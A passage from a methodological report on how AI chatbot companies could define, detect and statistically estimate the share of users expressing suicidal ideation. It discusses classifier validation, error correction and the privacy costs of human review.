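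Measuring how many people are affected requires counting users. This is less private than counting messages or conversations because it means keeping a weekly marker on each flagged account.

### Why a weekly share cannot become a yearly one

A weekly share of 0.15% would add up to 7.8% over a year (0.15% × 52) only if different people expressed suicidal thoughts every week. If the same people did so every week, the yearly share would still be 0.15%. If each affected user did so in four weeks of the year on average, it would be just under 2%. All three figures hold only if the same accounts are active all year, but many more people use a chatbot at some point in a year than in any one week.

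The 7.8% result is especially misleading because it looks plausible. A national survey of England in 2023/4 found that 6.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, according to Rethink Mental Illness' *Rates of people living with a common mental health condition* (2025). The survey doesn't confirm the 7.8% result, because it asked about thoughts of any severity and OpenAI's 0.15% leaves out the milder ones.

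Yearly rates can't be added together to get the rate for a longer period. In the same survey, the rate of suicidal thoughts was 6.7% a year, which would cover everyone in 15 years if different people had them each year. But only a little over one in four adults reported ever having had such thoughts, according to the charity Harmless, so many of them must have had them in more than one year.

Repeated use of chatbots follows a similar pattern. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey of young Americans, found that 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Based on how often they reported doing so, about 8% of all respondents asked at least monthly and about 3% at least weekly. The share who had ever asked was therefore about six times the weekly share, far less than 52 times. These figures are self-reported and cover advice in general,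 so the ratio may be quite different for suicidal thoughts, but they show how much of the use comes from the same people returning.

A company could measure the yearly share directly by keeping its markers for a year, but it would then have a list of vulnerable users for most of that time. If a regulator needs a yearly figure, following a small random sample of accounts would expose far fewer people.

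### Whose accounts to include

"Weekly users" can refer to different populations. OpenAI's 2026 article on adoption defines an active user as someone who sent a message in the past seven days, and its analysis excludes everyone under 18. *How People Use ChatGPT* also excludes minors, along with business accounts and logged-out users, as United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* points out. OpenAI's regular usage statistics, called Signals, exclude users who give an age under 18 and anyone who has opted out of having their chats used for training, according to OpenAI (2026).

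The October 2025 estimate describes its population only as users active in a given week, so readers cannot tell whether it includes teenagers, business accounts or people who opted out. Its 0.15% rate also may not apply to newer user totals. OpenAI passed one billion active users in 2026, but CTV News reports that this number covers all its products, including Codex, a programming tool. Taking 0.15% of a billion gives 1.5 million people, but this assumes that people who only use Codex disclose suicidal plans as often as ChatGPT users do.

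Leaving out a group can hide a problem without changing the overall rate much. Suppose 10% of users are teenagers, and 0.30% of teenagers express suicidal ideation, compared with 0.15% of adults. The overall rate would be 0.165%. A company that excluded teenagers would publish a slightly lower rate, 0.15%, but readers would not learn that the rate among teenagers was twice the rate among adults. Companies should therefore report age groups separately when the groups are large enough to protect their members' privacy.

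Excluding people who opt out of training respects their choice, but it could bias the result in either direction. They may avoid sensitive subjects, or they may have opted out because they write about such subjects. The company should therefore report how many accounts it excluded. It cannot reliably count users who are not logged in, since the same person may appear several times.

Published studies can also be unclear about who is in the denominator. The abstract of McBain and colleagues' paper describes it as a study of how often adolescents discuss mental health with chatbots, but the methods section mentions no selection by age. The percentages seem to describe conversations by people of any age, so readers should not quote them as figures about teenagers.

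### A specification to adopt

The definition below is meant for a weekly figure. It includes mild ideation, but as a separate count, so readers who prefer a stricter definition can leave it out.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Case | A user whose own words express suicidal ideation at Columbia level 1 or above |
| Severity | Count each user once, at the highest level reached that week. Publish levels 1–2, level 3 and levels 4–5 separately, and put recent preparations or attempts with levels 4–5 |
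| Implicit signs | Report them on a separate line and leave them out of the main total |
| Worry about others, research and general discussion | Not a case |
| Fiction and role-play | Not a case if clearly fictional. If analysts cannot tell, label it "unclear" and publish a range |
| Past thoughts | Not a case if the user indicates that they have ended |
| Unit | Users. If the company also publishes a share of messages, it uses the same definition and gives the total number of messages |
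| Period | Seven days, with the dates. No conversion to months or years |
| Denominator | All logged-in accounts that sent at least one message in those seven days, with a list of excluded groups and their size |
| Changes | When the definition changes, apply the old and new versions to the same week and publish both results |

The last rule would have helped most with the problem OpenAI warned about, that future figures may not be comparable. If a company's figure fell from 0.15% to 0.12% after it revised its definition, and the old definition still gave 0.15% for the new week, readers would know that the revision accounted for the whole drop.

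## Building the classifier and measuring its errors

Once a company has settled what counts as a case, it can build a classifier to apply the definition. Language models have made this fairly easy. Measuring the classifier's mistakes is harder and more intrusive, because somebody has to read real conversations to find them.

### From written rules to a label

The definition goes into a rubric, the written instructions that a language model receives with each conversation. Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, published its full rubric in *Beyond Simulations*, an audit it carried out with researchers at Northwestern and New York University. The model must answer 1 if a conversation should be flagged for suicide or self-harm and 0 if not. The rubric lists direct signs, such as a stated plan, and six kinds of indirect sign, such as hopelessness in which death seems the only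 way out. It also lists things to ignore, including figures of speech, anger about a job and fear of dying from an illness. The model should flag an ambiguous conversation only if it contains a worrying pattern.

A company that wants to count suicidal users would have to adapt this rubric, because Slingshot wrote it to decide when a flag is justified. It usually leaves out users who have passive thoughts of death but firmly deny that they would act and are seeking help. It may be right not to send them a crisis message, but a count based on the Columbia scale would include them at level 1 or 2. The rubric also covers self-harm without any wish to die, which isn't suicidal ideation. It also contains the statement that an earlier system did not flag the conversation, which is false for hundreds of conversations and could bias a model towards answering 0.

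A company can label text more cheaply with an embedding model than with a language model. The embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a simple program learns from labelled examples which numbers go with suicidal ideation. An embedding model can't follow instructions, so changing the definition of suicidal ideation requires new labelled examples, whereas with a language model the company can rewrite the rubric.

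Some companies instead use a ready-made moderation service that scores text for self-harm content. *Beyond the Flag* used its 516 Reddit posts to compare OpenAI's service with language models given a psychiatrist's rubric. The service separated the two more severe levels from the two milder ones about as well as the best language model, with an F1 score of 0.86 compared with 0.84. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number, where 1 is perfect. But the service put 69 of the 123 posts at the second-highest level into the highest one, and its F1 score averaged over all four levels was 0.40, compared with 0.56 for the language model.

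A company that wants to publish severity levels separately therefore needs a rubric, and even then the levels will be rough. No method scored above 0.32 on the level for passive suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrist who wrote the rubric also labelled the posts, so the language model's lead partly reflects how well it copied his judgment. Asking a model to reason before answering lowered its score from 0.56 to 0.44 on the long Reddit posts, but raised its accuracy from 72% to 77% on a second set of single sentences. Chatbot conversations resemble neither the posts nor the sentences, so a company has to test choices like this one on its own data.

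### A cheap first pass

Running an expensive model on every conversation is wasteful if nearly all of them are unrelated to suicide. Ash's live safety system therefore uses an embedding model to pick out any message that might be relevant, and then a slower language model checks only those.

*Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (Chen, Rajaram and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors at each stage of such a system. It used about 1.4 million notes from three Australian hospitals, which trained researchers had labelled for self-harm. In the first stage, a language model kept only 5% to 6.5% of the notes, and these included 97% to 98% of the true cases. In the second, the model classified each remaining note five times, and the majority answer was used. The two stages together found 90% to 95% of the cases, but more than half of their flags were wrong.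 A simple statistical model trained on labelled notes then made the final decision. This raised the share of correct flags to between 71% and 85%, but the share of cases found fell to between 80% and 85%.

Later stages cannot recover a case that the first stage drops. If the first stage catches 97% of cases and the second catches 93% of those, together they catch about 90%. Emergency notes are also easier to classify than chats, because they are short and a nurse has usually written down what happened.

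Alerts and helpline banners need a first pass because they have to cover every user, but a count can use a random sample. The best language model in *Beyond the Flag* cost $1.05 per 1,000 posts. At that price, labeling all 18 billion of ChatGPT's weekly messages would cost about $19 million a week, while labeling the messages of a million randomly chosen users, at 26 messages each, would cost about $27,000. Based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users are suicidal, that sample would include about 1,500 of them, and the company would not have to scan anyone else's conversations for the count.

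### Where to set the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. The table compares three thresholds on 10,000 imaginary users, 20 of whom expressed suicidal ideation. The middle row shows the classifier from the first section.

| Threshold | True cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of users flagged |
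|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 2 | 83% | 0.12% |
| Middle | 16 | 24 | 40% | 0.40% |
| Loose | 19 | 181 | 10% | 2.00% |

The true share is 0.20% in every row. Alerts to parents need a strict threshold and a helpline banner can use a loose one, but a count can use any threshold, as long as the company knows the error rates at that threshold and doesn't change it. In practice, thresholds do change. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content and that it was tuning the thresholds. A company should therefore keep a separate, frozen copy of its classifier for the count.

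Slingshot's researchers ran the language model, which they call the judge, four times on each conversation and set a threshold for how many runs had to flag it. In a September 2025 sample of 10,000 conversations, they required only one, and the judge flagged 576. Clinicians reviewed the 276 that Ash's live classifier had not caught and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of them. The clinicians could not sustain that much reading, so the researchers required three runs for a December sample. That threshold would have reduced September's flags to 258.

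It is unclear how many true cases the stricter rule would drop. The researchers report no failures among the 318 September conversations with only one or two votes, but they define a failure as a user at risk who received no crisis resources. Someone who wanted to count cases would need to know how many of the 45 that clinicians confirmed in September had only one or two votes, and the results don't show that.

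Repeated votes from the same model have limited value because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the safety of the chatbot's behavior in 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, five runs of the same model agreed at 0.92 to 0.98, while four different models agreed at 0.78. Combining different models doesn't always help either. In *Beyond the Flag*, a majority vote among three models did slightly worse than the best of them alone.

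### The cost of finding the errors

To measure a classifier's errors, people have to label a validation sample without seeing the classifier's answers. If 0.15% of conversations are true cases, they would have to read about 67,000 randomly chosen conversations (100 ÷ 0.0015) to find 100 cases. At a minute each, that would take one person about seven months of full-time work. It would also be a large intrusion on privacy, since more than 66,500 of the conversations would have nothing to do with suicide.

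A small number of cases is not enough to measure a classifier's sensitivity precisely. If the classifier catches 80 of 100 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. If it catches 8 of 10, the interval runs from 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be much use.

Stratified reading reduces the number of conversations reviewers need to read. They read many of the flagged conversations, where cases are concentrated, and a smaller share of the rest. If 40% of flags are right, they will find 100 true cases in about 250 flagged conversations. Those 250 are enough to estimate how many flags are wrong, but not how many cases the classifier misses, because missed cases are all among the unflagged conversations.

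Suppose reviewers then read 5,000 unflagged conversations, each from a different user, and find no missed case. If a share *p* of the unflagged users were missed cases, the chance of finding none in 5,000 would be (1 − *p*)^5,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* readings with no missed case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Among 800 million users, 0.06% is 480,000 people. If the classifier had correctly flagged 1.2 million users, it could have missed another 480,000, which would put its sensitivity at 71% even though the reviewers found no missed case.

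This outcome is plausible. The classifier in the middle row of the table misses one case in five, and the missed cases make up 0.04% of the users it doesn't flag. At that rate, reviewers who read 5,000 unflagged conversations would find no cases about 13% of the time. To lower the upper limit from 480,000 people to 48,000, they would have to read 50,000 unflagged conversations without finding a case, which would use up most of the reading the classifier saves compared with random sampling.

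Reviewers can read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases should be more common. They can also run a different classifier over the unflagged conversations and read the ones it flags. Both methods find more missed cases per conversation read than random sampling, but neither will find a case that every classifier scores as harmless.

### The audit of Ash

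*Beyond Simulations* combined several of these methods and is the most complete published example of such validation on real chatbot conversations. It used 20,000 conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December. The judge served as the second classifier. Two psychologists read each conversation that the judge flagged and Ash's live classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements. They found 45 true cases in September and 35 in December.

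In 77 of the 80 cases, Ash itself had given the user a hotline or similar resource even though the live classifier had not reacted. The other three all concerned self-harm. One user had used an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of a conversation, another had promised to contact someone but received no hotline number, and Ash had calmed the third without offering any resources. The researchers report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, but many of those 800 were false alarms. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the live classifier missed, the rate is 3.75%.

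For estimating a count, the more valuable part of the audit was a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations. Clinicians read these without knowing how either system had labelled them. The table compares the clinicians' labels with the judge's at the three-vote threshold.

| | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | 589 | 594 |
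| Total | 11 | 589 | 600 |

The judge caught all six cases, so its sensitivity was 100%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 100%. A judge that misses a third of cases could have produced the same result. Its specificity was 99.2%, with an interval of 98.1% to 99.7%. Of the 11 conversations it flagged, 6 were true cases, a positive predictive value of 54.5%. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, the share of all conversations in which a user at risk received no crisis resources could still be as high as 0.5%.

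The five false flags also show that the voting helped little, because the four runs tended to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, each run would have had to flag about 13% of harmless conversations for five to collect three votes. More than 40% of conversations would then have received at least one vote, but fewer than 6% did in September.

The figures for Ash would look much worse on a general chatbot. Six cases in 600 is 1%, several times the share expected on ChatGPT. Suppose the same judge labelled 100,000 conversations that included 150 true cases, and caught them all. At a specificity of 99.2%, it would also wrongly flag about 840 others, so only 15% of its flags would be right. It would flag 0.99% of conversations, when the true share was 0.15%. At the two ends of the interval for specificity, it would flag about 0.45% or 2%.

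Four of the audit's six authors work for Slingshot, and the conversations are not public, so outsiders can't check the labels. The sample also left out conversations with fewer than three messages, so it missed anyone who wrote one desperate message, read the reply and left. Still, the audit is unusually open about its method. It also intruded little on users' privacy, because clinicians read fewer than 950 of the 20,000 conversations, all from people who had agreed to research.

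### Other sources of text

Asking for consent is the most obvious way to reduce the intrusion, but it changes who is in the sample. Slingshot's researchers acknowledge that users who share data may differ from others in distress, trust or engagement. Any difference in how the two groups express suicidal thoughts would matter most for measuring sensitivity. People who trust a company enough to share their chats may write more openly, which would make the classifier look more sensitive than it is for everyone else.

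Public posts are easier to get, but they don't represent ordinary chats. The posts in *Beyond the Flag* all came from a forum about suicide, so they include none of the recipes, homework and computer code common in chatbot conversations. A classifier's specificity on such posts therefore can't tell us how often it would wrongly flag a novelist or a tired student. The posts also describe real people's distress, and few of those people expected researchers to label what they wrote.

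Synthetic chats, in which one language model plays the user, invade nobody's privacy. In principle, the profile researchers write for each simulated user also supplies the right label, but the chat may not match the profile. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians' ratings of simulated conversations matched the intended level of suicide risk only 72% of the time, and nearly all the mismatched ratings were lower than intended. Their ratings matched the intended openness about suicidal thoughts only 36.5% of the time. The clinicians rated the simulated users' communication as somewhat realistic, and found repetitiveness the least lifelike trait. Reserved users, whom a classifier is most likely to miss, are therefore the hardest to simulate reliably.

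A company can also have a few clinicians read real conversations in a closed setting, such as a secure computer that shows no usernames and doesn't allow copying. The conversations aren't selected by consent or topic, but a person still reads what users wrote. The sample will be small because there are few readers and the work is distressing.

These sources work best together. A company can develop its rubric on synthetic chats, which it can generate and discard freely. A closed team can then read a few hundred real flagged conversations, which is enough to measure false flags. Sensitivity requires the most reading, so the company can estimate it mainly from consenting users and check for gross errors with a few thousand unflagged conversations from other users. This estimate depends on consenting users wording their thoughts much as others do, and the company should say so when it publishes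 the figure.

### How far clinicians agree

All of this assumes that people label the conversations correctly. Researchers usually check by having two or more people label the same texts and calculating kappa, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa can be much lower than the rate of agreement. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters put 81 of 94 mental health conversations into the same one of seven categories, and kappa was 0.79. They also agreed on 80 of the 94 about a rule on crisis resources, but kappa was only 0.59. That label had fewer possible answers, so the raters would have agreed by chance about 64% of the time, compared with 33% for the seven categories.

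Labellers tend to agree about a person's condition once the rules are clear. In *Beyond the Flag*, three psychiatrists labelled the same 20 posts with kappas of 0.94 to 0.96 and never differed by more than one level. But that version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and all three psychiatrists work in the same hospital department. One man labelled the other 496 posts alone. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.91 for self-harm in emergency notes. The two psychologists in the Ash audit agreed on 332 of 343 conversations.

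Clear labeling rules take time to write. In *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three psychology graduate students labeled 300 excerpts from Chinese group chats. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.57 at first and rose to 0.73 after three rounds of revising the guidelines. It later settled between 0.84 and 0.88. The researchers discarded excerpts the students could not agree on, so a classifier tested on the rest is not tested on some of the hardest cases.

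Clinicians agree much less about whether a chatbot responded well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies after a 90-minute training session. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where anything below 0.40 counts as poor, and replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a consistent reason for their ratings. One cared most about avoiding harm, another about whether the person would seek help, and the third about cultural context and whether the chatbot stated its limits.

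Other studies found better agreement on replies, but still less than on users. Judd, Vaz and colleagues' *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) re-analyzed earlier ratings and found an average kappa of 0.73, with the lowest, 0.64, for whether the chatbot had directly recognized the risk. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If a company publishes both how many suicidal users it has and how many received a good reply, the second figure will probably depend more on who rates the replies than the first does on who rates the users.

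Even rare labeling mistakes matter when cases are rare. Suppose a reviewer reads 67,000 random conversations, finds all 100 true cases and wrongly marks one in every 1,000 of the others. The validation sample will then contain 167 marked cases, 67 of them mistakes, and a classifier that made no errors would appear to have a sensitivity of only 60%. It is enough for a second person to read the 167 marked conversations, since having them read everything would double the intrusion.

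### Coded wording and other languages

Reviewers and classifiers can miss suicidal users who don't write plainly. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things such as suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colors stood for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in symbols and colors, the live classifier did not react, but the chatbot recognized the code and offered crisis resources. The later messages would not have alerted anyone who had not seen the explanation, so a classifier needs the earlier messages too to catch such cases, just as ChatGPT needs its safety summaries.

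Shared slang causes the same problem on a larger scale. Wang, Yu and colleagues collected excerpts from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide, where people use abbreviations, words that sound alike and euphemisms such as "leave" for dying. In an analysis of 442 such signals, 37.6% of the high-risk excerpts contained only implicit ones. The true share may be higher, because the researchers found the excerpts by searching for a list of terms and would have missed other expressions. But people in these groups share a vocabulary that someone writing alone to a chatbot may not use.

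Context can also show that an alarming message is harmless. In one excerpt, a user wrote about suicide after losing a game, and a friend's reply made clear that the user was just frustrated. Giving language models the whole excerpt instead of only the suspicious message improved most of their scores by a few points, though at least one model did worse.

Most of the evidence on classifiers comes from English text, and error rates may not carry over to other groups. Chen and colleagues tested their system, without retraining it, at a hospital that serves culturally and linguistically diverse suburbs of Melbourne. It flagged 19% more notes than there were true cases. On later notes from the hospital where it was developed, it flagged 6% fewer than there were true cases. Comparing the two hospitals by their flagged notes would therefore have shown a difference that came partly from the classifier.

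Such gaps could be wider on a chatbot with users all over the world. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of cases in English and 50% in other languages, and half of all cases are in English. It would catch 65% overall. A company that measured sensitivity only in English and used that figure to correct the total would publish a number about a fifth too low, and most of the uncounted cases would be in the places where it knows least about its users. To avoid this, it has to validate the classifier separately in each major language. At 67,000 random conversations per language, ten languages would mean reading 670,000 conversations. Even with stratified reading and consenting users, the smaller languages may never yield 100 cases.

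## Turning flags into an estimate of prevalence

Once a company knows roughly how often its classifier errs, it can correct its count of flags with a few lines of algebra. But suicidal users are so rare that a tiny mistake in one of the error rates can change the corrected count by a third or more.

### Why rare cases produce so many false flags

In OpenAI's comparison, a disease affects one person in 10,000. A test that catches every sick person and flags only one healthy person in 1,000 would flag about ten healthy people for each sick one.

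OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which makes them 15 times as common as that disease. The table applies a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity to 800 million weekly users. Both percentages are invented because OpenAI has not published those of its own classifier.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,200,000 | 1,080,000 |
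| Everyone else | 798,800,000 | 798,800 |
| Total | 800,000,000 | 1,878,800 |

The classifier flags 0.235% of users, and about 57% of its flags are right. Publishing 0.235% as the prevalence would overstate it by more than half.

When cases are rare, false flags distort the estimate more than missed cases do. A classifier that misses one case in ten makes the figure 10% too low, however rare the cases are. False flags come from everyone else, so they inflate the figure more as cases get rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the social network Pinterest, which estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. In the paper's example, 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of all flags are wrong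 and the raw figure is nearly double the true one.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have used a standard correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. It starts from the fact that every flag is either a true case that the classifier caught or a non-case that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

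Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives:

flagged share = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line starts with the share of users flagged and subtracts the share that the classifier would flag if nobody were suicidal. Dividing by the bottom line scales up what remains, mainly to make up for missed cases. For the imaginary classifier, the result is (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00135 ÷ 0.899, which is 0.15%.

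The formula gives the right answer here because it uses the classifier's exact error rates. Suppose instead that the true specificity is 99.95%, but the company estimated it at 99.9% from its validation sample. The classifier now wrongly flags about 399,000 users and flags 0.185% of all users in total. The company still subtracts 0.1 percentage points for false flags, then divides the remaining 0.085% by 0.899 to get about 0.094%. It would report roughly 756,000 suicidal users when there are 1.2 million. If the true specificity were 99.8% and the company still assumed 99.9%, it would estimate 0.26%, or about 2.1 million users.

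Misjudging sensitivity matters much less than misjudging specificity. If the company believed its classifier caught 80% of cases when it caught 90%, the corrected figure would be 0.169%. This ten-point error changes the estimate by about an eighth, while an error of 0.05 percentage points in specificity changes it by more than a third.

Reviewers would have to check about 15,000 users who are not cases to measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, and about 384,000 to measure it to within 0.01 points.

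At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected figure by default. They apply the formula when the false-flag rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured level, or when the gap between machine and human labels grows too large. In the example above, the false-flag rate is more than 40% of the measured level. The classifier would need a specificity of about 99.985% before the company in that example could safely leave out the formula.

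### A corrected figure below zero

The correction can produce a negative prevalence, as it does with the published numbers from the mental health study by McBain and colleagues. Under their broad definition, the classifier flagged 4.90% of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They report a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, so the formula gives (0.049 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.87 + 0.95 − 1) = −0.001 ÷ 0.82, or about −0.1%.

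*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a negative prevalence estimate arises when the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share of flags, whatever the true prevalence. If the specificity really were 95%, the classifier would flag 5% of conversations even in a collection where nobody mentioned mental health, but it flagged slightly fewer.

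The result shows that the classifier's specificity in the whole collection must differ from its specificity in the validation sample. It doesn't mean that 4.90% is wrong. Nor does it mean that none of the conversations were about mental health, since human reviewers found some that were.

The validation sample does look different from the full collection. McBain and colleagues describe its 370 conversations as randomly selected, but their reported error rates are consistent with each other only if about 10% of the 370 were true cases and the classifier flagged about 50 of the 370 (13% to 14%). The classifier flagged 4.90% of the full collection, so a random sample of 370 would contain about 18 flagged conversations on average and would almost never contain 50.

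The agreement between the two human reviewers supports this. They agreed on 94% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.65. If both marked conversations at a similar rate, those numbers imply that each put about 9% of the sample in the mental health category. This rate may be higher than 4.90% because the researchers deliberately included more conversations that were likely to be relevant, a common way to save reading time, or because the yes-or-no label in the validation test was broader than the rule behind that figure.

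If the sample contained extra flagged conversations, prevalence can be estimated from the positive predictive value instead. The extra flags don't distort this value, because reviewers still see a fair sample of the flags. The reported value is 67%, so correctly flagged conversations make up 67% of 4.90%, or 3.3%, of the total. Reviewers also found that about 2% of the unflagged conversations in the sample were missed cases, which adds 1.9 points. The resulting estimate is about 5%, close to the raw figure.

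The same paper therefore supports an estimate of zero or 5%, depending on how the researchers chose the 370 conversations in the validation sample. Anyone who publishes error rates should also publish the rule for drawing that sample. The error rates can't be used to correct the study's finding that 0.21% of conversations met its narrow definition, because the reviewers did not test the classifier against that definition.

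### How false flags add up for each user

A classifier usually labels one conversation at a time, but the company wants to count users. If one flagged conversation is enough to count a user, every extra conversation is another chance for a mistake. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless conversations, a far lower rate than that of any classifier described so far. About 0.2% of users with 20 harmless conversations in a week (1 − 0.9999^20) would then be counted by mistake, which is more than the 0.15% whom OpenAI estimated to be at risk. The language model in the Ash audit wrongly flagged about 0.8% of harmless conversations, and at that rate about 15% of users with 20 harmless conversations would be counted by mistake.

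The number of false flags also depends on how much people use the chatbot. With a false-flag rate of 0.01% per conversation, a user who has three conversations a week has a 0.03% chance of being falsely flagged that week, and a user who has 100 has a 1% chance. If everyone started chatting twice as much, the share of users flagged by mistake would roughly double, raising the raw figure even if nobody had become more distressed.

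This arithmetic assumes the mistakes are independent, and they often aren't. A novelist writing a story about suicide might trigger a false flag every day but would count as only one wrongly flagged user. At the extreme, if the same few people triggered all the false flags, only 0.01% of users would be wrongly flagged. The true rate lies between 0.01% and 0.2%, and a company can find it only by testing the classifier on whole user-weeks.

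Sensitivity per user also rises with the number of relevant conversations. If a classifier catches 70% of these conversations and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of flagging someone who writes about suicide in three separate conversations, but only a 70% chance of flagging someone who does so once. The count therefore misses a larger share of the people who disclose least often.

The police have a similar problem with long documents. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to label 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force. Many logs had several segments, and each log received the highest level of evidence that the model found in any of them. The model found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of logs, but the estimate fell to 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%) after correcting for errors measured by human reviewers.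 The researchers mainly blame uncertain labels that were too sensitive. Taking the highest level made this worse, because one wrong label could decide the result for a whole log.

Testing whole user-weeks reveals more about each person than testing single conversations. For flagged users, reviewers can limit how much they read by starting with the flagged conversations and stopping as soon as they confirm a case. They can't narrow the search this way for users without a flag, because a missed disclosure could be in any of their conversations.

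### Stratified audits

Stratified reading can also estimate prevalence directly. If reviewers check separate samples of flagged and unflagged users, the company can estimate the true cases in each group and add them, without using the Rogan-Gladen formula. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned from a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates the idea with an imaginary opinion poll in which 5% of a large group and 50% of a small group support a policy. A random poll of 200 people has a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. If the pollster interviews twice as many people from the small group as a random poll would, then weights each group by its share of the population, the margin falls to 3.4 points, still with 200 interviews.

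For the imaginary 800 million users, the company would take these steps:

1. Run the classifier and record the flagged share, 0.235%.
2. Have reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users. If they find 575 true cases, then 57.5% of 0.235%, or 0.135% of all users, are cases that the classifier caught.
3. Have reviewers check 20,000 randomly chosen unflagged users. If they find three true cases, then 0.015% of all users are cases that the classifier missed.
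4. Add the two shares to get 0.150%.

This calculation doesn't use sensitivity or specificity, so a small error in the specificity can't distort it. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on the three missed cases the reviewers found. Each represents about 40,000 users, while each flagged user they checked represents about 1,900. If they had found six missed cases, the estimate would have been 0.165%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Checking the same number of users completely at random would have made the interval about two and a half times as wide.

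YouTube uses a more elaborate version of this method to estimate its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. It sorts videos by classifier score into four risk groups, adds a fifth for videos without a score, and has trained staff check a random sample of views from each. For the first quarter of 2021, it reported a rate of 0.18%, with a margin of 0.01 percentage points. That is close to OpenAI's 0.15%, so events this rare can be measured precisely. But according to Barnett, YouTube samples about 4,000 views a day, or nearly 1.5 million a year. Reviewing that many videos is expensive, and reviewing that many private chats would also seriously intrude on users' privacy. The margin covers only sampling error, since Barnett did not assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

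Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection instead of using fixed groups. The chance rises with the item's risk score and the number of people who saw it. An item that is 50 times as likely to be sampled as another counts for one-fiftieth as much in the estimate, so sampling more risky items doesn't inflate the result. In three policy areas, this method produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

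Sampling that depends too strongly on risk scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, very strong dependence made the interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate setting did. The few violations with low scores carried very large weights, like the three missed users in the example above. A company that counts suicidal users should expect this problem, because people who express themselves indirectly may get the lowest scores.

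*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used an AI model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, took a third approach. The researchers first searched for reports that might mention a pregnancy, then applied the Rogan-Gladen formula only to those. About 78% of the reports in the validation sample were true cases, so small errors in specificity mattered little. They note that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, false flags outnumber true cases unless specificity is nearly perfect, and the corrected count becomes meaningless. Someone counting suicidal users this way would still have to estimate how many the first search missed.

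### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts with a random sample that both people and the classifier label. Its name comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), who proved that it gives valid intervals without any assumptions about the algorithm that makes the predictions. For suicidal users, it would work like this:

1. Run the classifier on a million randomly chosen users. It flags 0.235%.
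2. Have reviewers label another 20,000 random users without seeing the classifier's answers, and run the classifier on the same users. The reviewers find 30 cases, while the classifier flags 47 users.
3. Work out the classifier's net overcount in the smaller sample. It is 17 in 20,000, or 0.085 percentage points.
4. Subtract the overcount from the large sample's figure: 0.235% − 0.085% = 0.150%.

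The overcount is the 20 false flags minus the three missed cases, so the company doesn't have to estimate the two error rates separately. It matters that the 20,000 are a random sample of the same population, because the overcount among people who agreed to share their chats might differ from everyone else's.

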